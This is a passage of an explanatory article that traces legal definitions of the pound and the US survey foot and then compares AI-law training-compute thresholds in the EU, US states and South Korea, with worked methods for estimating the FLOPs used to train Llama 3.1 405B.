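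F. J. Erroll, the President of the Board of Trade, told the House of Commons that the metal standards had changed slightly over the years, and that the yard and the pound had changed with them (Hansard, 1962). He said the new pound would be "one-thousandth of a grain lighter", or about 0.065 mg, which agrees with the difference between the old and new conversion figures. The actual change depended on the cylinder's mass when the law came into force. If the cylinder had already lost 0.06 mg since 1883, the new definition did not change the pound's mass.

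The *Weights and Measures Act 1963* (1963) defined the pound as "0.453 592 37 kilogramme exactly". This part of the Act took effect on 31 January 1964, according to *The Weights and Measures Regulations 1963* (1963).

The Act's first section defined the pound as a fixed fraction of a kilogram, but its second made the cylinder the "United Kingdom primary standard" of the pound, which officials had to use as the reference for maintaining all other standards of that unit. The cylinder could serve as the standard without defining the pound because the Act also required the Board of Trade to have the value of each primary standard determined from time to time. These measurements could now show that the cylinder's mass differed from one pound, which was impossible under the old law because the cylinder weighed one pound by definition.

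After 1964, the cylinder was a copy, though the Act still called it a standard. If a careful weighing had then given it a mass of 0.45359240 kg, officials would have treated it as 0.03 mg too heavy and allowed for the excess whenever they used it. Before 1964, the same result would have meant that the conversion figure needed correcting.

Ministers presented this arrangement as temporary. The 1963 Act made the cylinder the primary standard "until other provision is made" and set up a nine-member commission to advise on such matters. In a debate reported in Hansard (1963), Cyril Bence, a Scottish MP, asked for copies of the yard and the pound in Edinburgh, since all the existing ones were in London. David Price, a junior minister, replied that the clause was a "holding provision" until the commission had considered where and how to keep the standards, and Bence withdrew his amendment.

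The *Weights and Measures Act 1985*, which replaced the 1963 Act, lists the same cylinder but omits the words about other provision. The version current in August 2026 still has both rules, more than 60 years after the number replaced the cylinder as the definition.

Parliament's definition also stayed in force, unchanged, after the pound's ordinary use in trade ended. Since 1 January 2000, the pound has not been on the Act's list of units that traders may use as their main measure. A shop may still state a weight in pounds beside the weight in kilograms if the metric figure is more prominent.

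### From a metal kilogram to the Planck constant

Erroll told MPs that the new yard would be more secure than the new pound. An international conference had redefined the metre in 1960 as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of an orange-red light from krypton-86 atoms, so the yard no longer depended on a metal bar. The kilogram was still defined by a piece of metal, which Erroll said was newer than the British pound. John Rankin, an MP from Glasgow, asked whether the government would keep copies of the wavelength in various parts of the country. Copies are unnecessary because any laboratory with the right equipment can produce the light.

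Until June 2020 the 1985 Act defined the kilogram as "equal to the mass of the international prototype". The bureau near Paris kept the prototype in an underground vault, and access required three officials with three different keys. These precautions against damage could not prove that its mass was constant, and an average divergence of around 50 micrograms between it and its copies left that in doubt.

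For a pound defined as a fixed fraction of that cylinder, the effect is easy to calculate:

0.45359237 × 50 micrograms ≈ 23 micrograms, or 0.023 mg

If the whole divergence came from the prototype losing mass, the pound became 0.023 mg lighter over about a century of comparisons. If instead the copies gained mass and the prototype did not change, the pound stayed the same. The possible change is ten times the earlier 0.0023 mg difference between the British and American conversion figures. The figures for the pound had more decimal places than the kilogram's stability justified.

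On 20 May 2019 a new international definition tied the kilogram to the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics. *The redefinition of the SI units*, published by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes such constants as the most stable references available. British law adopted the definition on 13 June 2020. Hansard attributes the delay to the agreement on leaving the European Union, which required the United Kingdom to make the change on the same day as the member states. For almost 13 months, British law and the international system defined the kilogram differently, though its size was the same under both.

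A constant can define a unit of mass because of the units in which physicists express it. The Planck constant, written *h*, is a number of joule seconds, and one joule second is one kilogram square metre per second. Other constants already defined the metre and the second. Once scientists fixed the number for *h* as well, only one size of kilogram was possible:

1 kg = *h* ÷ (6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴) × 1 s/m²

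To turn this equation into an actual weight, a laboratory needs an experiment. Physics World gives the Kibble balance as an example of the equipment. It compares mechanical with electrical power in two stages:

1. A coil of wire hangs in a magnetic field, and a current *I* through the coil supports an object of mass *m*. The object's weight equals the magnetic force, so *mg* = *BLI*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *B* is the strength of the field and *L* is the length of the wire.
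2. The operator then moves the coil through the same field at speed *v*, which produces a voltage *U* = *BLv*.

The strength of the field and the length of the wire are hard to measure accurately, but they appear in both equations as the same product, *BL*. Combining the equations removes it:

*m* = *UI* ÷ (*gv*)

Physicists can measure the voltage and the current by quantum effects that depend on *h*, so they can use a fixed value of *h* to calculate a mass in kilograms. Before 2019 they used the same experiment to measure *h* from an object of known mass. The prototype was then exactly 1 kg, and the value of *h* had an uncertainty. Now that *h* is fixed, the prototype's mass has an uncertainty, as the platinum pound's has had since 1964.

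The pound is still legally 0.45359237 kg. That number did not have to change when the law tied the kilogram to the Planck constant instead of a prototype cylinder. British law also keeps a metal kilogram, as well as the metal pound. The primary standard of the kilogram in the *Weights and Measures Act 1985* is a platinum-iridium cylinder marked "18", Britain's copy of that prototype.

### The foot that surveyors kept

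The 1959 agreement made the foot exactly 0.3048 metre, but American land surveyors did not have to adopt it. The notice let them keep the foot of 1893, renamed the US survey foot, for data from the national surveys:

1 survey foot = 1200/3937 metre ≈ 0.30480061 metre

The survey foot is longer by 2 parts in a million, which comes to about 3 mm in a mile. That is unimportant for measuring a garden, but surveyors record the position of a point as its distance from an origin that may be hundreds of miles away. For a point recorded at 2,000,000 feet, the choice of foot makes a difference of 4 feet:

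2,000,000 × 0.000002 = 4 feet

The change in the foot was too small for shopkeepers to notice, but it could cause errors in a national survey. Anyone who read an old record using the new foot would have looked for the surveyed point in the wrong place, so agencies would have had to convert their records or label every figure with the foot it used.

The new foot changed the number of feet in a nautical mile, although the distance remained 1,852 metres. American officials had given the figure as 6,076.10333 feet in 1954, and it became 6,076.11549 feet.

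The mismatch dates from 1893, when officials kept the 1866 figure of 39.37 inches to the metre, although measurements shortly before the Mendenhall Order had given 39.37009. They considered the older figure accurate enough for surveying and easy to remember. Judson notes that the measured value differed from the 1959 definition by only 2 parts in 9 million. If Mendenhall's office had used the measured value, the point recorded at 2,000,000 feet would have been off by less than 6 inches instead of 4 feet.

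The 1959 notice set no date for ending the exception. Surveyors were to keep using the old survey foot until it became "desirable and expedient" to readjust the national survey networks. In 1975 the government was still publishing explanations of the difference between the two feet. NIST and the National Geodetic Survey retired the survey foot at the end of 2022, 63 years after the agreement.

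## What AI laws say the threshold is

Since 1964, British law has defined the pound with one number and the word "exactly". The definitions of compute thresholds are almost as short, and four of the six in this table use the same figure, 10²⁶. But the laws differ in which operations and stages of training count, and in what happens when a model exceeds the threshold.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Number | Operations | Stages included | Second test | Legal effect |
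|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2); in force | more than 10²⁵ | floating-point | "cumulative"; a recital lists pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning | none | presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities |
| European Commission guidelines; in use, not binding | more than 10²³ | floating-point | computing that directly updates the model's parameters | the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | indication that a model is general-purpose |
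| US Executive Order 14110; revoked January 2025 | more than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | integer or floating-point | not stated | none | duty to report to the federal government |
| California SB 53; in force | more than 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | revenue above $500 million adds duties | definition of a "frontier model" |
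| New York RAISE Act; takes effect 1 January 2027 | more than 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | as in California | as in California | definition of a "frontier model" |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree; in force | at least 10²⁶ | floating-point | "cumulative" | advanced technology and serious, widespread impact | safety duties |

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generated. Reinforcement learning is further training that rewards a model for good answers.

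### Which operations the wording covers

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, bases the threshold on the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training, measured in floating-point operations. California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations". Some AI chips can also calculate with integers, which are whole numbers.

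Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations and 4 × 10²⁴ integer operations. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, but on a literal reading of Article 51(2) only the floating-point operations would count, and the model would be below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The same threshold would cover the model if it used the American wording, which counts both kinds of operation. Most training uses floating-point numbers, so for now the difference is likely to affect few models.

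The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation is also odd. It includes both arithmetic and assignments, in which the computer stores a value without calculating anything. Engineers usually leave assignments out of their counts, and so do the formulas in the Commission's guidelines, so a literal count would be higher than the figure developers report.

In the integer example, the choice of wording changes the total by a third. British law left a similar but far smaller gap until 1878, when it specified that the pound was a weight in a vacuum.

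### A presumption about capability

Once training is shown to have taken more than 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that the law treats this as established unless evidence proves otherwise. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

A general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as a model "with systemic risk", which means it could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Its provider (the company that puts it on the EU market) must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

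The legal boundary is therefore capability, and the number of operations is evidence of it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong in the class, and its provider has to make the case that it doesn't. A model trained with fewer operations also belongs if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can designate such a model itself, but it has to make the case without the presumption.

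Britain's lorry weight limit has no such procedure. The operator of a 45-tonne lorry cannot avoid the limit by proving that its axles do little damage to the road.

### How a provider can contest it

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply it:

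1. The provider estimates the total compute before the main pre-training run. If the model will exceed 10²⁵, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describes the method.
2. The provider may include arguments that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks. Evidence can include test results, or forecasts of them if training is not complete.
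3. The Commission considers whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced or presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission will not accept safety measures as such a reason. In its view, a model that needs safeguards against a systemic risk still has that risk, and the safeguards are part of what the provider must do about it.

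A provider that contests the classification must still meet its duties while the Commission decides. Suppose a model crosses the threshold on 1 March and the Commission decides on 1 June. The duties apply from 1 March whatever the decision. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it notifies the provider on 1 June, but the provider is still responsible for any earlier failure to meet them.

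Even after acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later based on other criteria. If the Commission designates the model this way, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

It is uncertain how easily providers can win a challenge. The guidelines treat "most advanced" as a level that rises over time, and the Commission will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and had mediocre test results should therefore have a better case than one whose model used 5 × 10²⁶. But the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" suggest that successful challenges should be rare. If many ordinary models exceed 10²⁵ operations, the Commission will have to either grant many exceptions or leave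 models in the class even though they are plainly not among the most advanced.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers only since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

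### The Commission's lower number

The AI Act also has lighter duties for every general-purpose model, such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act defines these models as ones that show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of tasks. It gives no number of operations for this class, so the Commission supplied one in its guidelines. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

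The European Commission's final guidelines call the compute threshold only "an indicative criterion", which is weaker than a presumption. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, records that the draft proposed a rebuttable presumption, with 10²² as an example of the threshold. The final number is higher. The Commission explains that its earlier examples included small models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, which it decided were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

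The guidelines give examples of models that the compute figure alone would misclassify. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. In exceptional cases, a model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations can be general-purpose if its abilities are broad enough.

The Commission took the figure from the compute that developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters, because a recital to the Act gives a billion parameters as a sign of generality. It estimated the compute for eight such models. Two of them show how rough the match is:

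- Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² operations. It passes the recital's size test but is below the Commission's number.
- Model C has 0.6 billion parameters and took 1.3 × 10²³ operations. It fails the size test but is above the number.

Model C is smaller but processed about eleven times as much text. The Commission prefers compute because it combines model size with the amount of training data, so a single threshold can replace two. Compute is a reasonable first check, as long as nobody treats 10²³ as the definition.

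### Thresholds in American law

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first legal compute threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the federal government about the training, the security of the model and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The Commission's figure for general-purpose models is also 10²³, but this is a coincidence, because the American figure was for specialised models that might be dangerous at a much smaller size.

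The order also required reports on large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. All these figures were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its reporting duties.

California then enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks.

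Because this is a definition, a developer cannot rebut it. A general-purpose model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model even if it performs badly, while a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ is not. The legislature acknowledged this weakness in its findings, noting that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

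California's revenue test affects a developer's duties but not whether its model is a frontier model. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and one had revenue of $400 million in the previous calendar year and the other $600 million. Both models are frontier models, so both companies must publish basic information when they release them and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only the second company, whose revenue exceeds the Act's $500 million threshold, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Its civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

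An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a different second test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for a 10²⁶ run, the cost test would have exempted models trained with up to roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and falling chip prices would have raised that limit.

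The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the cost test and copies California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer almost word for word. Some duties are stricter than California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years. Penalties for large developers rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

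Federal policy has made the future of both state laws less certain. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, aims to limit state AI regulation. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. New York's governor nevertheless signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

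A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. That would take an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. A clause in SB 53 makes it give way wherever federal law overrides it, but the clause adds little because the US Constitution already requires this.

### South Korea's number in a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It imposes safety duties on companies whose AI systems reach a cumulative amount of training compute, but leaves the amount to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Under the decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and can seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These companies must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents.

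The Korean threshold is "at least" 10²⁶ operations, whereas the American laws require more than 10²⁶. Nobody could detect this difference of a single operation. The additional conditions matter much more. In the EU, exceeding the threshold is enough to start the duties, and the provider must then argue for an exception. In South Korea, the duties begin only if the system also meets the other conditions.

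### Binding numbers and non-binding methods

None of these laws contains a formula for calculating the total number of operations. California and New York only list the stages of training that count, and the AI Act's recital only gives examples.

The European Commission's guidelines describe methods for estimating compute and allow an estimate to be off by up to 30%. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A provider may count differently if it believes the Act supports its reading, but it risks a fine and a court case. The Commission has less freedom, because EU courts generally expect it to follow its own published guidelines unless it can justify a departure.

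In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act may adopt regulations to implement it, and a counting method adopted this way would bind developers. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify which models they cover, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

The 1824 Act on weights put its method for restoring the pound in the statute itself, so an inaccurate figure for the weight of water remained law until 1855. The Commission could correct a similar mistake by revising its guidelines, but a revision could also change which models exceed 10²⁵ without any vote on that number.

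### A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose chatbot with 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, counting every stage, and offers it in all these places.

| Law | Compute as a multiple of the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 5 | presumed to have high-impact capabilities; the provider must notify the Commission and may contest |
| Commission's indicator | 500 | very probably general-purpose |
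| Executive Order 14110 | 0.5 | no report due, even before the revocation |
| California SB 53 | 0.5 | not a frontier model, whatever the company's revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 0.5 | not a frontier model |
| South Korea | 0.5 | no safety duties under the compute rule |

A 30% error in the estimate would not change any of these results, because the estimate is far from both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

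The company's plans could change these classifications. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has begun training a frontier model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. If the company has used 5 × 10²⁵ operations so far in a run it expects to reach 1.2 × 10²⁶, it is already a frontier developer. If it intended to stop at 5 × 10²⁵ but later adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the total becomes 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model. In the EU, neither change would alter the model's class, though the extra compute would make the presumption harder to contest.

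The type of training data can matter even more than the total compute. If the company had used its 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a specialised model on DNA sequences, the model would probably not be general-purpose under the AI Act or a foundation model under the state laws, so their thresholds would not apply. Under the 2023 order, its training compute would have been 500 times the biological threshold.

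## Counting the operations in a training run

No AI law gives a formula for training compute, but engineers use two. One uses the model's size and the amount of training data, and the other uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the figures for both.

### Six operations per parameter per token

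A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on each token involves two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training software works out how each parameter contributed to the error in that prediction, so that it can adjust the parameter. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition:

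1. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That takes 2 operations.
2. In the backward pass, the software uses the parameter to pass the error back to the previous layer of the model. That takes another multiplication and another addition.
3. It also calculates how the error depends on the parameter itself, and adds this to the results from other tokens. That takes 2 more.

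The total is 6 operations per parameter per token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This treats a multiplication and an addition as two operations, even on chips that do both in one step.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and its pre-training used 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵

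Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is nearly four times the European threshold and 38% of the American one.

The coefficient of 6 applies only when training adjusts every parameter. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, for example when they teach an existing language model to recognise images. A frozen parameter doesn't need step 3, so it takes 4 operations per token instead of 6. If a developer trained a 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with 90 billion of the parameters frozen, the total would be 4.2 × 10²³ operations instead of 6 × 10²³.

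### The extra cost of long texts

Language models also compare each token with the tokens before it, a process called attention. The comparisons themselves involve no parameters, so the short formula leaves them out. Their cost per token rises with the length of the text. For a model with Llama's proportions, the addition to the short formula is approximately

length of text in tokens ÷ (12 × width)

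where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Llama's width is 16,384, which gives:

- for texts of 8,192 tokens: 8,192 ÷ 196,608 ≈ 4%
- for texts of 131,072 tokens: 131,072 ÷ 196,608 ≈ 67%

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the share of training on the longer texts at about 5%. The average addition is then about 7%, which raises Llama's total to 4.07 × 10²⁵. The study's detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. It concludes that the short formula is good enough in most cases, and for Llama it is. But a developer that used the formula for a similar model trained entirely on the longer texts would miss 40% of the operations.

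The European Commission's guidelines offer the short formula for some "large" language models. A footnote defines a model as large if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. For texts of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,900. Llama has 405 billion parameters, so it easily counts as large, even though the formula leaves out 40% of the operations at this length. The footnote appears to name the wrong quantity, since the calculation above depends on the model's width. Llama's width is only 1.5 times 10,900, so a test based on width would have indicated that the formula might be inaccurate.

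Even the detailed figure depends on a convention. The model only uses comparisons between a token and earlier ones, but some software also calculates the comparisons with later tokens and then discards them. Counting those would double the operations counted for attention and bring Llama's total to 4.34 × 10²⁵. Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for the model use 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, which comes to 4.13 × 10²⁵ over 15.6 trillion tokens. That is 9% above the short formula, about what one would expect if Nvidia included the discarded comparisons.

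The short formula also fails for models that use the same parameters many times on one input. An image model may apply a small set of parameters at every position in a picture, so a larger picture takes more operations with the same number of parameters.

### Chips, speed, time and utilisation

The hardware method needs no information about the model's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

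Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier calculations. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* also covers the 405B model, and puts its training time at 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. This chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Meta reports utilisation of between 38% and 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts, and 41% with 16,384 chips and texts of ordinary length. The calculation is:

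1. 30.84 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
2. 1.11 × 10¹¹ × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶ operations at peak speed
3. 1.10 × 10²⁶ × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Utilisation of 38% would make the total 4.2 × 10²⁵, and 43% would make it 4.7 × 10²⁵.

The middle figure is 19% above the short formula's result and 11% above the detailed one's. Meta's card gives only total chip-hours, which may include time lost to crashes and restarts, or some work after pre-training. If so, multiplying all the hours by the utilisation of a smoothly running job would overstate the number of operations.

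The two methods are less independent than they look. Meta reports what engineers call model FLOP utilisation. To calculate it, they multiply the tokens processed per second by the number of operations that a formula assigns to each token, then divide by the chips' peak speed. When someone puts this percentage into the hardware method, the peak speed cancels out:

chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation = tokens processed × operations per token

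Agreement between the methods is therefore a good check on the number of tokens and the running time, but it can't show that 6 operations per token per parameter is the right count. Similarly, two bronze yards made of the same alloy could agree with each other and both be wrong.

"Utilisation" can also mean the share of time in which a chip is doing any work at all, which is what monitoring software often reports. A chip could be busy 95% of the time while averaging 41% of its peak speed. Using 95% in the formula would put Llama's total at 1.04 × 10²⁶, more than twice the correct result. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it. (A GPU is the type of chip that developers use for most AI training.) The formula only works if this means the share of peak speed.

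Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method to regulators. Outsiders can check parts of it with help from the company that supplied the computing, and the developer doesn't have to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. The method also counts unusual training procedures automatically. But it can't easily separate two jobs running on the same chip, which matters if only one of them counts toward the legal threshold.

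### Counting at peak speed

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, accepts two approaches in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. One is a formula based on the model's design, which the Forum describes as more precise and often preferable. The other multiplies the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation.

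For Llama, 30.84 million chip-hours are 1.285 million chip-days:

1.285 × 10⁶ days × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶

This approximation gives a count 2.9 times that of the short formula, which puts the model above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York.

| Method for Llama 3.1 405B | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| short formula | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
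| short formula plus attention | 4.07 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Nvidia's figure per text | 4.13 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| chip-hours at 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| chip-hours at peak speed | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

The peak-speed figure would be a poor reason to call Llama a frontier model under either state's law, because those laws concern the operations used in training, and Meta's chips performed fewer than half the operations in that row.

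Multiplying chip-days by peak speed still gives a useful ceiling, because a chip can't exceed its peak speed. If the result is 6 × 10²⁵, the model must be below 10²⁶, whatever its utilisation. If the result is 1.10 × 10²⁶, someone has to calculate further. The Forum similarly suggests that a developer can start with the hardware approximation and use the result to decide whether it needs a more precise method.

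The ceiling holds only if the developer uses the right peak speed. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on 16-bit ones. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit speed in its calculation might undercount the operations. For chips that run jobs in different formats at the same time, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, which may overstate the total but shouldn't understate it.

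### How far the methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of 0.68 either way. Erben and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair when models range over many powers of ten. But a difference of that size could change whether a model near a threshold exceeds it. Outsiders made these estimates from published figures, so a developer with complete records should be able to estimate more accurately.

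The Commission lets providers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. Because the 30% is a share of the reported figure, a 1.4-fold gap can fall on either side of the margin:

- If a provider reports 1.4 × 10²⁵ and the truth is 1.0 × 10²⁵, the error is 29% of the reported figure, which is acceptable.
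- If it reports 1.0 × 10²⁵ and the truth is 1.4 × 10²⁵, the error is 40%, which is not.

If a provider reports a total below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, the model is under the European threshold even if the actual count is 30% higher. If the reported total is above about 1.43 × 10²⁵, the model is over the threshold even if the actual count is 30% lower. Between those figures, an estimate can meet the Commission's standard of accuracy and still put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, a provider might honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵. That error is within the permitted margin, but Article 51(2) still refers to the actual amount. By comparison, the unexplained change in the pound's value between 1844 and 1883 was 1 part in 2 million.

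Erben and colleagues also suggest calculating both estimates and taking their harmonic mean, a type of average that leans towards the lower figure. Suppose the short formula gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ and the hardware method gives 1.4 times as much, 1.176 × 10²⁵. The ordinary average is 1.008 × 10²⁵, just above the European threshold. The harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10²⁴, just below it:

2 × 8.4 × 11.76 ÷ (8.4 + 11.76) = 9.8

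The harmonic mean is more robust to one very high estimate, but it gives more weight to one that is too low. It would be a bad choice if developers were more likely to undercount than to overcount, and they have an incentive to undercount.

### The Forum's counting principles

Besides choosing a method, a developer has to decide which calculations count. The Forum proposes these rules:

- Count every numerical operation equally, whatever its precision.
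- Leave out calculations that the software repeats only to save memory.
- Leave out versions of the model that the developer discarded.
- Allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the small calculations that rescale numbers between layers.
- Treat several networks as one model only if the developer trained them together at some stage. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter are two models, even if users always meet them together.
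- If several variants of one base model exceed the threshold, require a report only on the best of them in each fixed period, such as six months.

The last rule concerns reporting more than counting. Erben and colleagues agree with the Forum on most of the counting, and the Commission agrees with it on precision, repeated calculations and failed experiments. Discarded versions, synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) all raise the question of which computation belongs to a model. Repeated calculations, sparse models and precision affect the count even when everyone agrees which training run to measure.

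The Forum's members build the models that these laws cover, and most of its rules lower the total, which is a reason to examine each rule on its merits. For example, the 5% allowance is harmless for most models, but a developer with a total of 1.02 × 10²⁵ could use it to report 9.8 × 10²⁴ and fall below a 10²⁵ threshold.

### Repeating calculations to save memory

The forward pass produces many intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs later. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory. Developers often discard most of them and calculate them again when the backward pass reaches the relevant part of the model. This recomputation can amount to a second forward pass, which adds 2 operations per parameter per token:

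2 (forward) + 2 (forward again) + 4 (backward) = 8

The higher coefficient appears in published formulas. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes one from the developers of Megatron-LM, software for training large models:

training time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters ÷ (chips × speed achieved per chip)

If a project used this formula to calculate its achieved speed, multiplying that speed by the number of chips and the training time gives a total that includes recomputation, which the short formula leaves out.

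For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the choice decides whether the European threshold applies:

- 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold
- 8 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵, above it

The difference is a third, slightly more than the Commission's 30% margin.

The wording of the AI Act would support the higher figure, because Article 51(2) refers to computation "used for" training and the chips perform these operations during training. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, providers need not count recomputation. This makes sense given the purpose of the threshold. If two developers trained identical models on identical data, but only one had enough memory to store the activations, the other would use a third more operations without producing a more capable model. California's and New York's definitions list stages of training but do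 not deal with repeated operations, so a developer just under 10²⁶ has less guidance in those states.

Meta's engineers reduced memory use in other ways, so they could do most of Llama's training, on texts of about 8,000 tokens, without recomputation. The right coefficient is therefore 6. A coefficient of 8 would give a total of 5.05 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of which the chips never performed.

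### Models that use only some of their parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are sparse and use only some of their parameters for each token. In the most common sparse design, a mixture of experts, the model contains many smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The short formula should count only the active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for a given token.

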